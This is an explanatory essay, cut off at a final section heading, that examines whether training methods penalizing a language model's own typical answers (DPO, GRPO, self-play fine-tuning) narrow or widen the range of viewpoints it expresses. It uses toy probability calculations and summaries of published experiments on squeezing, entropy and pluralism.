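# Does suppressing a language model's own typical answers reduce the range of viewpoints it expresses?

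## Training a model against its own answers, and what pluralism means

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further, in stages called post-training, to answer questions and follow instructions. In much of this later training, the model writes an answer, a person or a program marks it as bad, and a training step makes that answer less probable. Many questions have several defensible answers, and researchers disagree about whether penalizing the ones a model usually gives makes room for the others or leaves the model with an even smaller set. The answers that could be gained or lost include minority opinions, replies in dialect and unconventional solutions.

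A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Since the softmax never yields exactly zero, every possible answer has some probability, though for most prompts a few answers have nearly all of it. A typical answer is one that the model gives high probability for a prompt, and the modal answer is the most probable one. "Typical" here refers to the model's answers and not to people's, so a third of the public may hold a view that the model almost never gives.

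### What marks an answer as bad

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term negative learning for any training that reduces the likelihood of selected outputs, including training that makes a model forget private or copyrighted text. An own-output penalty is the narrower case in which training suppresses outputs that the model itself generated. These penalties differ in how they select the outputs to suppress.

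Some training methods penalize a model's answer only because it is not the reference answer. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, called self-play fine-tuning. The previous version of the model answers prompts that already have human-written answers, and training favors the human's answer over the model's without anyone checking whether the model's was good.

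More often, a judge or checker has rejected the answer. The judge may be a person comparing two answers, or a reward model, which is a second model that learns from human or AI judgments to score answers. A checker is usually a program. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics training problems and tested each answer with a program. In one arm of the experiment, they updated the model only on the answers that failed.

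The remaining reason to penalize an answer is that the model gives it too often, whether or not the answer is right. Antislop, for example, targets stock phrases that a model uses far more often than human writers do.

These marks treat valid but rare answers differently. An answer is valid if it is correct or reasonable by some stated test, however seldom the model gives it. A sound checker does not penalize a correct solution for being unusual. A comparison can penalize a valid answer, because one of the two answers has to lose even when both are good. When the mark is difference from a reference, every answer the model writes is the losing one in its pair, including the valid ones. A penalty on overuse spares rare answers by design and penalizes common ones, many of which are also valid.

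### How the penalty enters training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually the first stage of post-training, trains the model on example answers. It minimizes −log p(y), averaged over the examples, where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to example answer y for its prompt. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the examples. It contains no explicit penalty on other answers, which lose probability only because the total must stay at one.

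The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives a practical reason for penalizing rejected answers during preference optimization. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone made the model worse on every evaluation, but training on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers improved it.

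The preference method in that pipeline is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a way to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Each training item holds a prompt, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. The method also keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference, with probabilities p_ref. The loss is

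−log σ(m), with m = β·log( p(w) / p_ref(w) ) − β·log( p(l) / p_ref(l) ).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. The margin m grows as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, relative to where both started. Wang and colleagues rewrite the loss, for the purpose of a single training step, as a sum of two parts:

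- a raising part, −ω·log p(w), which makes the preferred answer more likely;
- a lowering part, +ω·log p(l), which makes the rejected answer less likely.

The weight ω equals β·σ(−m). It starts at β/2, when the model and its reference are identical, and shrinks toward zero as the margin m grows, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change the model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they left this weight out. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while both answers lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the training pair.

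Reinforcement learning works from a numerical reward r(y) for each answer the model produces. Its usual objective for language models is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and the reference, which measures how far the model's distribution has moved from the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues credit this KL penalty with maintaining the diversity of the model's output and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to p_ref(y)·exp( r(y) / β ). Two answers with equal reward therefore keep the ratio they had in the reference model. If every valid answer earned the same reward, the exact solution would leave the proportions among valid answers unchanged.

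In practice, however, developers training models on reasoning tasks often set the KL coefficient very low or drop the KL term, as Zhu and colleagues note. Without that term, every distribution that avoids the penalized answers earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't determine how the freed probability is divided among the remaining answers. The division depends instead on the sequence of training steps.

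It also matters whose answers the steps act on. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from another model or an earlier version. Two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), are on-policy. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and penalizes those that score below the group's average, so with a graded reward it can penalize even a decent answer. Standard DPO is off-policy because it trains on a fixed set of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues intended the pairs to be sampled from the model's own fine-tuned version, but they expected people to reuse public datasets, and people do. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in Olmo 3's preference data for which a larger model,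 Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answers and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected ones. Training on those pairs involved negative learning but no own-output penalty, so results from such training are only indirect evidence on the question.

### Five valid answers and one penalty

To see how probability moves, suppose a prompt has five valid answers, A to E, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. Suppose also that each whole answer is a single choice with its own logit.

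The simplest way to suppress A is to delete it and rescale the other probabilities. B, C, D and E then have probabilities of 0.625, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.025. Each has grown by a factor of 2.5, so B is still 25 times as likely as E.

Unlike deletion, a training step also changes the logits of the other answers. Penalizing answer y lowers its logit by η(1 − p_y), where η is the step size, and raises the logit of every other answer v by η·p_v, in proportion to the probability v already has. With η = 1, penalizing A lowers its logit by 0.40 and raises B's by 0.25, but E's by only 0.01. The table compares this result with deletion and with the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective when A has a reward of −1, the others have 0 and β is 1.

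| Answer | Start | Delete A and rescale | One penalty step on A | KL-penalized optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0 | 0.454 | 0.356 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.403 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.161 |
| D | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| E | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Ratio of B to E | 25 | 25 | 31.8 | 25 |

The penalty made the distribution as a whole flatter, but it made the part that excludes A more lopsided. The fourth column shows that every answer except A became more likely, and entropy, the standard measure of how evenly probability is spread, rose from 1.06 to 1.18. Someone defending the penalty could cite both increases, while a critic could use the same column to show that B took about three quarters of what A lost and E gained barely a tenth of a percentage point.

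Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* that this lopsidedness is general. For a step of this form, the entropy among the unpenalized options never increases, and a larger step can only push their proportions further from where they began. This is because the step multiplies each unpenalized option's weight by exp(η·p_v), which is larger for likelier options, so the proportions stay the same only if those options were equally likely to begin with. When the penalized answer is already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to the answer that was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect.

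Zhu and colleagues derive nearly the same rule, but each change is multiplied by a further p_y because their loss contains the probability itself rather than its logarithm. The direction of each change stays the same, but a penalty on a rare answer becomes much weaker. Considering only this extra factor, a penalty on E is one sixtieth as strong as a penalty on A.

The toy example is a simplification because it extends to whole answers a result that Yeo and colleagues state for the next token at a fixed point in a text. Real answers share tokens and depend on the same network weights, so lowering the probability of one answer also lowers the probability of similar ones. Wang and colleagues also warn against inferring the long-run effect of DPO or PPO from the effect of a single penalty, because the part of the loss that raises the probability of some answers acts at the same time and the model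 keeps changing. To test this, they took the fully trained model's answers and measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether each part of the loss moved the model toward them. In PPO and GRPO, the part that raises probabilities did, while the part that lowers them mostly moved the model away, which they interpret as preserving alternatives. They measured the direction of training and did not count viewpoints.

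### Three kinds of pluralism

A to E could be five political positions or five ways of phrasing one position, and the arithmetic would be the same. To talk about viewpoints, we need a definition. The usual ones come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three meanings of "pluralistic" for a model.

A model has Overton pluralism if its response to a question covers all the reasonable answers. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that a public regards as acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. How large a swath has to be is open to dispute. A window that is too wide creates a false balance between strong and weak positions, while one that is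 too narrow excludes minority views that a penalty might threaten, so their disappearance would not count as a loss.

Steerable pluralism requires a model, when asked, to give an answer that faithfully reflects a particular value, school of thought or group of people. Somebody has to decide which perspectives the model should be able to adopt, and a broad label such as a nationality makes caricature more likely.

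Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. No population is an obvious choice for a general-purpose assistant. The model would also express a harmful opinion often if that opinion were common in the population.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three kinds of pluralism to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. They imagine that 50 percent of residents want to expand them broadly, 30 percent want to expand them with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep current access. An Overton-pluralistic answer presents all three positions. A steerable model, told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, argues consistently from that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model, sampled many times, supports the three positions in about 50, 30 and 20 percent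 of its answers.

Now suppose a model answers this question a hundred times with "expand, with exemptions for residents and deliveries", always in the same five-paragraph format with the same closing sentence. Its developers penalize the format and the stock phrases. Afterwards the hundred answers include a letter to a newspaper, a dialogue between neighbors, a terse memo and a joke about parking, but all still recommend expansion with exemptions. Diversity of text, meaning how much the answers differ in wording or form, has risen a great deal. Coverage is still one position out of three, and the distance from the residents' distribution is also unchanged, since 70 percent of the model's answers would have to change sides to match it. Conversely, three sentences from a single template, one for each position, would score badly on any measure of varied wording but would cover the whole range.

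Wu and Bodhwani conclude that coverage, the share of human-supported positions that a model expresses, must be measured together with validity, the share of the model's positions that people support. Paraphrases also must not count as new views. Without both requirements, a model could improve its score by padding its answers or inventing opinions.

The language models that researchers often use as judges have trouble telling paraphrases from distinct views. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics from a debate website and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in five versions, borrowing style and detail from Reddit comments. This produced 3,810 texts expressing the same 762 opinions. Human raters checked a sample of 100 and gave the rewrites 4.92 out of 5 for fidelity to the original opinion. When the team mixed such texts and asked language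 models how many distinct opinions a passage contained, the models tended to overestimate. An automatic judge that makes this error would report a gain in pluralism when only the wording had changed.

A model can also do well on one kind of pluralism and poorly on another. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) grouped the sentences of human book reviews by what they were about, then looked for the same groups in reviews by several language models. With suitable prompts, some models covered nearly the full range of perspectives, but the rarer ones appeared far less often than in the human reviews. Those models did fairly well by the Overton standard but poorly by the distributional one. The study compared finished models and did not isolate any training method, so it doesn't show whether a penalty caused the shortfall.

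A single score for distributional match can hide the loss of a minority view. In another example from Wu and Bodhwani, people in some group choose among three answers at rates of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, which looks like a good fit, but the model assigns zero probability to an answer that one person in ten chooses.

Most experiments that penalize a model's own answers measure entropy, wording or the number of problems solved, and very few count viewpoints. The disagreement about how the penalty affects viewpoints therefore rests largely on inference from those other measures. One position is that the penalty narrows the range of viewpoints, because the freed probability goes to answers that were already likely and rare valid answers fall further behind. A second is that it widens the range, because typical answers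 crowd out the rest and suppressing them makes other answers more likely to appear. A third is that the penalty by itself determines little, and the range depends on the target toward which the training as a whole moves the model.

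## The view that penalizing a model's own answers narrows viewpoints

Penalizing a model's own answers could narrow its range of viewpoints through two mechanisms. Training may penalize the wrong answers, because an unusual answer is easy to mistake for a bad one. Even when the penalized answer is bad, most of the probability it loses may go to the answer that was already most likely. Researchers documented these mechanisms in studies of answer quality, token probabilities and mathematical reasoning, not viewpoints.

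### When an unusual answer counts as a bad one

Self-play fine-tuning treats every answer the model writes as the loser against a human-written reference, so good answers sometimes lose. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, criticize it for this and propose a filter. Their method, Self-Contrast, has five steps:

1. The researchers train a model, Mistral-7B, on example answers.
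2. The model writes 32 answers to each prompt, or 64 in the largest runs.
3. A second model converts each of these answers, and the reference answer, into a vector of numbers. Similar texts get similar vectors.
4. The researchers set aside the answers closest to the reference, since those may be good, and draw up to 16 rejected answers from the rest. On two general-purpose datasets "the rest" was the least similar quarter. On a third dataset, which covers safety, it was the least similar three quarters.
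5. DPO trains the model to prefer the reference to each rejected answer.

No person or reward model judges the answers, so the method relies on the assumption that good answers to a prompt resemble one another while bad ones go wrong in many different ways. Liu and colleagues introduce this assumption with Tolstoy's line about happy families and illustrate it with three prompts. One asks for swear words, and the preferred reply is always a refusal. Another is an arithmetic problem whose answer is 11. The assumption is much weaker for the third, in which a person who can't sleep asks for advice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this question has no standard answer, and they describe the preferred replies mostly by their form: on topic, detailed, and organized with bullet points. A short reply asking what keeps the person awake might be just as good, but it would differ greatly from a bulleted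 reference answer.

The same thing could happen to a minority opinion. In the car-free streets example, 20 percent of residents want to keep current access. Suppose the reference answer argues for broad expansion, and three of the model's 32 answers defend current access. If those three are among the eight answers in the least similar quarter, and the researchers use all eight, DPO lowers the probability of every defense of current access the model wrote, even though none of them was wrong.

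The three might not fall in that quarter, because similarity between vectors can reflect topic, length and format as well as stance. A terse memo supporting expansion might be less similar to the reference than a long essay opposing it. In that case, the model would lose unconventional forms more than minority positions.

Liu and colleagues checked how often good answers were rejected. They scored the answers with a reward model and counted a rejection as correct only if the answer scored below the reference. Answers close to the reference included the most wrongful rejections, so filtering them out improved the labels. Filtering too strictly made the labels even more accurate but the trained model worse, because very dissimilar answers are often irrelevant and teach the model little. However, if the reward model marks down dialect or unusual opinions, the check counts their rejection as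 correct.

Self-Contrast worked by the usual measures. On one dataset, Self-Contrast with 16 rejected answers per prompt raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational quality, from 6.78 to 7.41. Ordinary DPO on ranked answers reached 7.22. Liu and colleagues did not measure variety, and a developer who looked only at these scores would have no reason to suspect that it had fallen.

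### The squeezing effect

The second mechanism, the squeezing effect, doesn't depend on labeling mistakes. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described it in a 2025 conference paper that became part of Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. In the thesis abstract, Ren attributes the effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent", meaning badly placed steps that lower an answer's probability.

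In the earlier example with five valid answers, one penalty step with η = 1 against the rarest answer, E, lowers E's logit by 0.99 and raises A's by 0.60, B's by 0.25, C's by 0.10 and D's by 0.04. The table gives the resulting probabilities and those for a step against B.

| Answer | Start | One step against E | One step against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.696 | 0.796 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.204 | 0.086 |
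| C | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| D | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| E | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

Penalizing E could take at most 0.01 of probability from it, yet A gained almost 0.10. More than nine tenths of that gain came from the unpenalized answers B, C and D. Entropy fell from 1.06 to 0.87, whereas the earlier penalty on A had raised it. The last column is perhaps a bigger problem for suppressing typical answers. B is also typical, since the model gives it a quarter of the time, but penalizing it lowers C, D and E as well.

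If A is the most probable answer and is not the one penalized, a step of any size raises its probability. After the step, every answer v other than the penalized answer y has probability p_v·exp(η·p_v)/Z, where Z is the sum of the new weights. The old probabilities sum to one and no weight grows by a factor larger than exp(η·p_A), so Z is smaller than exp(η·p_A). A's weight grows by exactly that factor, so its probability rises.

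For a small step there is also an exact condition for the others. An unpenalized answer gains only if

p_v > S − p_y,

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities, or equivalently the chance that two answers sampled from the model are the same. In the example S is 0.43. Penalizing E therefore sets the bar at 0.42 and penalizing B sets it at 0.18, and A alone clears either one. Penalizing A puts the bar below zero, so all the other answers gain. The more a model already repeats itself, the larger S is, and the more answers lose when the penalty falls on anything but the modal answer.

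Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, prove a closely related lemma for the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. When the penalized token is not the model's top choice at that position, the top choice's logit increases the most. They conclude that penalizing the top-ranked token can flatten the distribution, while penalizing lower-ranked tokens can sharpen it. The lemma concerns the next token in a piece of reasoning, so applying it to whole opinions requires the same simplification as the five-answer example.

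### Measurements in trained models

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, report the most dramatic figures. They trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic-HH, a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Training lowered the log-probability of the rejected answers by 26.35, as expected. It also lowered that of the preferred answers by 11.90, which makes a whole answer about 150,000 times less likely, or each token about 11 percent less likely in a hundred-token answer. Unrelated answers fell by 27.55, more than the rejected ones. The log-probability rose only for the model's top choice, by 5.85.

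Mouiche and Bahi call the fall of the preferred answer likelihood displacement, a term they take from Noam Razin and colleagues. The preferred answer loses probability during DPO even as its lead over the rejected one grows, and the DPO loss allows this. If both answers in a pair express minority views, training could in principle make both less likely and the majority view more likely.

The five-answer example can't reproduce likelihood displacement. If D is preferred and E rejected, the indirect effects of raising one and lowering the other cancel, so D's logit rises, E's falls, and the others don't change. In a real model, the two answers share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, training penalizes each token in the rejected answer with no matching increase at the same position, so squeezing can occur there.

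Mouiche and Bahi also tried a remedy, weakening the penalty on a rejected answer once that answer had become very unlikely, and the results help to identify the cause. The fall in unrelated answers shrank from 27.55 to between 1.42 and 3.86, and the preferred answers gained slightly. The remedy also keeps the part of the loss that raises preferred answers active for longer, so it doesn't test the penalty alone. Still, the result fits the squeezing account well, because the remedy eases the penalty where that account predicts the most damage.

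The effect was much smaller in other models. With the same preference data, the preferred answers lost 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, which is about the same size. On a second dataset, they gained 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. All the rejected answers came from fixed datasets rather than from the model being trained, so the training used negative learning but did not penalize the model's own outputs. An unrelated answer is also not the same as a valid minority answer, so its loss shows that training lowered the probability of answers no one had targeted, but not that any opinion disappeared.

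The evidence on penalizing a model's own answers comes from mathematics. Peng and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the first, second and third most likely tokens during GRPO. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the top token's average log-probability rose almost to zero, or near certainty, while the second and third fell below −8 and −10, or about one chance in 3,000 and one in 22,000. But GRPO raises the probability of correct answers as well as penalizing failed ones. Probability concentrated more strongly on the top token when the researchers trained only on correct answers. It still concentrated when they trained only on failed ones, but more slowly, so the penalty was the weaker of the two causes in this experiment.

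They also measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that has lost its less common lines of reasoning should do worse with many attempts, even if its first attempt has improved. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks. "Many attempts" means 128 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 256 for the other two.

| Model | One attempt, before → after GRPO | Many attempts, before → after GRPO |
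|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.2 → 23.3 | 68.9 → 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.8 → 41.7 | 76.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.4 → 46.5 | 75.9 → 71.6 |

Only the largest model lost noticeably. Peng and colleagues then changed how the training treated both correct and failed answers. For correct answers, they spread part of the increase in probability over the three likeliest tokens. For failed answers, they made the penalty 10 percent stronger wherever the failing token was the model's top choice. With these changes, the many-attempt score after training rose to 76.5 for the 32B model and 80.5 for the 7B model. Their method for reducing narrowing therefore includes a heavier penalty on the model's most typical choice. However, it spreads the increase over only the top three tokens, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't directly recover useful continuations ranked lower.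 Rare answers are the most likely to begin with such continuations.

*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions and gave each model 128 attempts at five sets of 30 olympiad-level problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 60 of the 150 problems at least once before training and between 54 and 56 afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 52 to between 71 and 76. Huo and colleagues suggest that small models start with a sharper distribution, which GRPO sharpens further, while larger ones have more knowledge to draw on. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the largest model lost the most in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

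Two further measurements by Huo and colleagues give little support to the narrowing view. They measured how similar a model's solutions were to one another, and GRPO barely changed the score, from 88.34 to 88.18. They also tested for squeezing directly by measuring the log-probability of the answer a model gives when it always picks its most likely token. On one set of competition problems, GRPO raised it from −124.3 to −122.4. On the next year's problems, the reported values for three differently trained models agree to seven decimal places, which looks like a copying error, so this check deserves little weight.

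### Collapse among equally good answers

The worry about viewpoints is about losing acceptable answers, not wrong solutions to a mathematics problem, whose loss harms no one. Two small simulations address the case where all the answers are acceptable.

In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of self-play in which the model writes five answers to each prompt and a small preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training lowers the probability of answers that win less than half the time. In a synthetic example, they show that this procedure may settle on a single answer even when several are equally good. This is probably because the ideal update multiplies the probabilities of two equally good answers by the same factor, so if one becomes more likely by chance, the update doesn't correct the difference. Adding a term that rewards entropy kept more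 than one of the good answers.

Peng and colleagues built a similar test in which a program chooses one of four actions three times in a row, and six of the possible sequences earn the reward. After training with GRPO, the program produced only one of the six. With an added entropy bonus, it produced all six, but more than half of its outputs were wrong. With the researchers' own method, it kept producing all six and made no errors.

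Results with a real language model are much milder. Tang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in wording among 16 answers to the same prompt, where a lower score means more variety. Without a KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point, the score rose only slightly, from 0.751 after the first round to 0.758 after the third. They give no score for the model before training, so an earlier drop in variety could have been missed. With the penalty, the score fell from 0.747 to 0.691, and the answers also won more often in an automated comparison. Self-BLEU measures only shared wording, so sixteen paraphrases of one opinion could still get a low score.

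Some researchers see some concentration as a benefit. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) show theoretically that on-policy reinforcement learning and some contrastive methods quickly concentrate probability on a subset of the high-reward answers. Supervised training moves more slowly because it tries to raise the probability of all of them at once. They think this difference helps explain why the faster methods perform better. Concentration is surely a benefit when the aim is one good answer, but when the high-reward answers are different reasonable opinions, it leaves some of them with less probability than others that scored no better.

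### How often does training penalize a rare answer?

The main objection to the squeezing argument is that training would seldom penalize rare answers. On-policy training penalizes only answers the model has just written, and the model writes E once in a hundred attempts. With eight samples per prompt, the number Peng and colleagues and Huo and colleagues used in mathematics, E would appear in about 8 percent of groups. Most penalties would apply to A, and penalizing A flattens the distribution.

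The arithmetic supports the objection up to a point. Suppose a judge rejects every answer with equal force. E's logit then falls by 0.99 in one step out of a hundred and rises by 0.01 in each of the other ninety-nine, so on average it doesn't move. The same holds for every answer. Tang and colleagues rely on this identity when they subtract a constant from each answer's score without changing the average update. More generally, the average change in the logit of answer v is

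η·p_v·(R − r_v),

where r_v is the rate at which the judge rejects v, and R is the average rejection rate over everything the model writes. If the judge rejects unusual answers more often than that average, they lose ground on-policy as well. This is where the two mechanisms meet, because a label based on resemblance to a reference is likely to produce just such a difference. But even a perfect checker that never rejects a valid answer leaves some tilt. All the valid answers gain at the expense of the wrong ones, in proportion to the probability they already have, and A's logit rises sixty times as much as E's.

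Huo and colleagues point out that any one unlikely answer will probably not appear in a batch, but there are so many unlikely answers that some usually will. They say this to defend their own method, which collects unlikely answers in order to make them more likely, but it applies equally to penalties. If a tenth of a model's probability is spread over a hundred answers, eight samples will include at least one of them 57 percent of the time. The squeeze can also happen when the target is common. B appears in a quarter of all samples, and a step against it moved more probability to A than a step against E did.

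Some methods also select for unusual answers. Self-Contrast draws 32 samples per prompt, which gives E a 27 percent chance of appearing at least once. If E is unlike the reference, the filter keeps it as a candidate for rejection while removing many of the typical answers whose penalties would have offset the squeeze.

Off-policy training has no such offset. A fixed dataset can keep presenting the same rejected answer long after the model has stopped producing it. Mouiche and Bahi went through their pairs five or six times, and an answer whose log-probability has dropped by 26 would almost never appear in fresh samples. DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, but this did not prevent the collapse in their experiment. Squeezing should therefore be worst off-policy. This is an inference, because Mouiche and Bahi used only fixed pairs while Peng and colleagues and Huo and colleagues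 sampled from the model as it trained, and the studies also differed in their tasks, models and losses.

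## The view that suppressing typical answers makes room for others

The opposite view is that the alternatives are already in the model and will appear more often once training makes the dominant answer less likely. A model's probabilities sum to one, so if it gives one answer 60% of the time, all the others share the remaining 40%, however good they are. Verbalized sampling, a prompting method in which the user asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities, also relies on the alternatives already being in the model.

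The five-answer example supports this view as long as the penalty falls on the most likely answer. One step with η = 1 against A raised the probability of every other answer, though B gained most. In any distribution, a small step against the most likely answer raises all the others, because S, the chance that two samples match, never exceeds that answer's probability, so the bar S − p_y is at or below zero.

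Penalizing A a second time makes B the most likely answer, so the next step has to penalize B. The table shows three steps, each penalizing whichever answer is most likely at the time.

| Answer | Start | After a step on A | After another step on A | After a step on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.454 | 0.267 | 0.384 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.528 | 0.363 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.182 |
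| D | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| E | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

C's probability has nearly doubled, and no answer has a probability above 0.39. But the chance of seeing E at least once in ten samples has risen only from 10 percent to 12 percent. The penalty shifts probability mostly to the answers that were already next most likely.

### Training only on wrong answers

The main experimental support comes from mathematics. Zhu and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only its correct solutions, only its wrong ones, or both, using GRPO or PPO. They tested each copy on the MATH benchmark and two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The table shows the percentage of problems each copy solved with one attempt and with 256.

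| Training | MATH, 1 → 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 → 256 | AMC23, 1 → 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 → 96.9 | 6.1 → 46.7 | 41.0 → 100.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 → 91.2 | 11.6 → 43.3 | 62.6 → 92.5 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 → 96.9 | 10.0 → 53.3 | 60.9 → 100.0 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 → 95.5 | 10.3 → 50.0 | 61.7 → 97.5 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 → 96.3 | 8.5 → 43.3 | 62.0 → 97.5 |

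Penalizing errors improved accuracy on the first attempt about as much as the other methods did, even though the model never trained on a correct solution. With 256 attempts at each problem, the copy trained only on correct solutions did worse than the untrained model on all three tests. The copy trained only on wrong solutions matched the untrained model on two tests and beat it on AIME 2025 by two problems out of thirty. So the penalty preserved the range of problems the model could solve, but there is little sign that it widened that range.

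Entropy followed a similar pattern. On the MATH test problems, it stayed close to the untrained model's level under wrong-only training and dropped quickly under correct-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. This agrees with Peng and colleagues, who found that the penalty was the weaker cause of concentration.

Results from a second model, Qwen3-4B, are better evidence that a penalty can bring out a hidden ability. The model has a "thinking" mode for longer reasoning and a plain mode, and Zhu and colleagues trained and tested the plain one. After wrong-only training, the plain mode solved 94.0 percent of MATH problems on the first attempt, close to the 94.5 percent that the model reached in thinking mode before this training. Correct-only training did not improve the plain mode. However, GRPO, which uses both correct and wrong solutions, reached 93.9 percent, so wrong-only training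 was not the only way to bring out the ability.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that sampling is part of the reason rewarding correct answers narrows the range more than penalizing wrong ones. Training can reward a correct answer only if the model happens to produce it, and the model produces likely answers more often. Suppose A to E are all correct, but a sample contains only A, B and C. With a reward of 1 and β = 1, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective multiplies the weights of those three by about 2.7 and leaves D's and E's unchanged, so B goes from 25 times as likely as E to 68 times. If training penalizes only wrong answers, it doesn't matter which correct answers are in the sample, and the ratio stays at 25. The exact solution leaves out the tilt toward likely answers that individual training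 steps add. Gai and colleagues also point out that the sampling bias has the opposite effect among wrong answers, where the most likely errors lose the most, which flattens that part of the distribution.

Zhu and colleagues add that the penalty for a given mistake stops once the model no longer makes it. Even so, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training only on wrong solutions. Including correct solutions at a tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which are already unusually strong at mathematics, and the result may depend on that. Unlike a penalty on mistakes, a penalty on typical answers has no natural stopping point, because some answer is always the most common.

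It's also unclear how far results from mathematics apply to opinions. Two answers about car-free streets can make opposite recommendations, but correct solutions to these math problems all reach the same final answer and differ only in how they get there. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures variety by how little the wording of a solution overlaps with that of the others and by the share of its formulas that appear in none of them. Two solutions can score well on both measures and still give the same answer.

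A result from Gai and colleagues suggests that variety is more useful when a question has many good answers. They tested an entropy bonus, which rewards a more even spread of probability, and counted the distinct correct solutions to four kinds of problems. These included Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle, and Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a target number.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of the bonus on success within 8 attempts |
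|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks are a small sample, but if the pattern holds, questions with several defensible positions should be among those that benefit. An entropy bonus distributes probability differently from a penalty. In the five-answer example, the penalty on A raised B's logit most and E's by only 0.01. An entropy bonus of the same strength raises C's logit most, by 0.12, and E's by 0.04. Zhu and colleagues see this as a drawback, since the bonus also promotes implausible tokens merely because they are unlikely. The same effect would help rare but valid opinions, but neither method can distinguish them from nonsense.

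### Suppressing overused phrases

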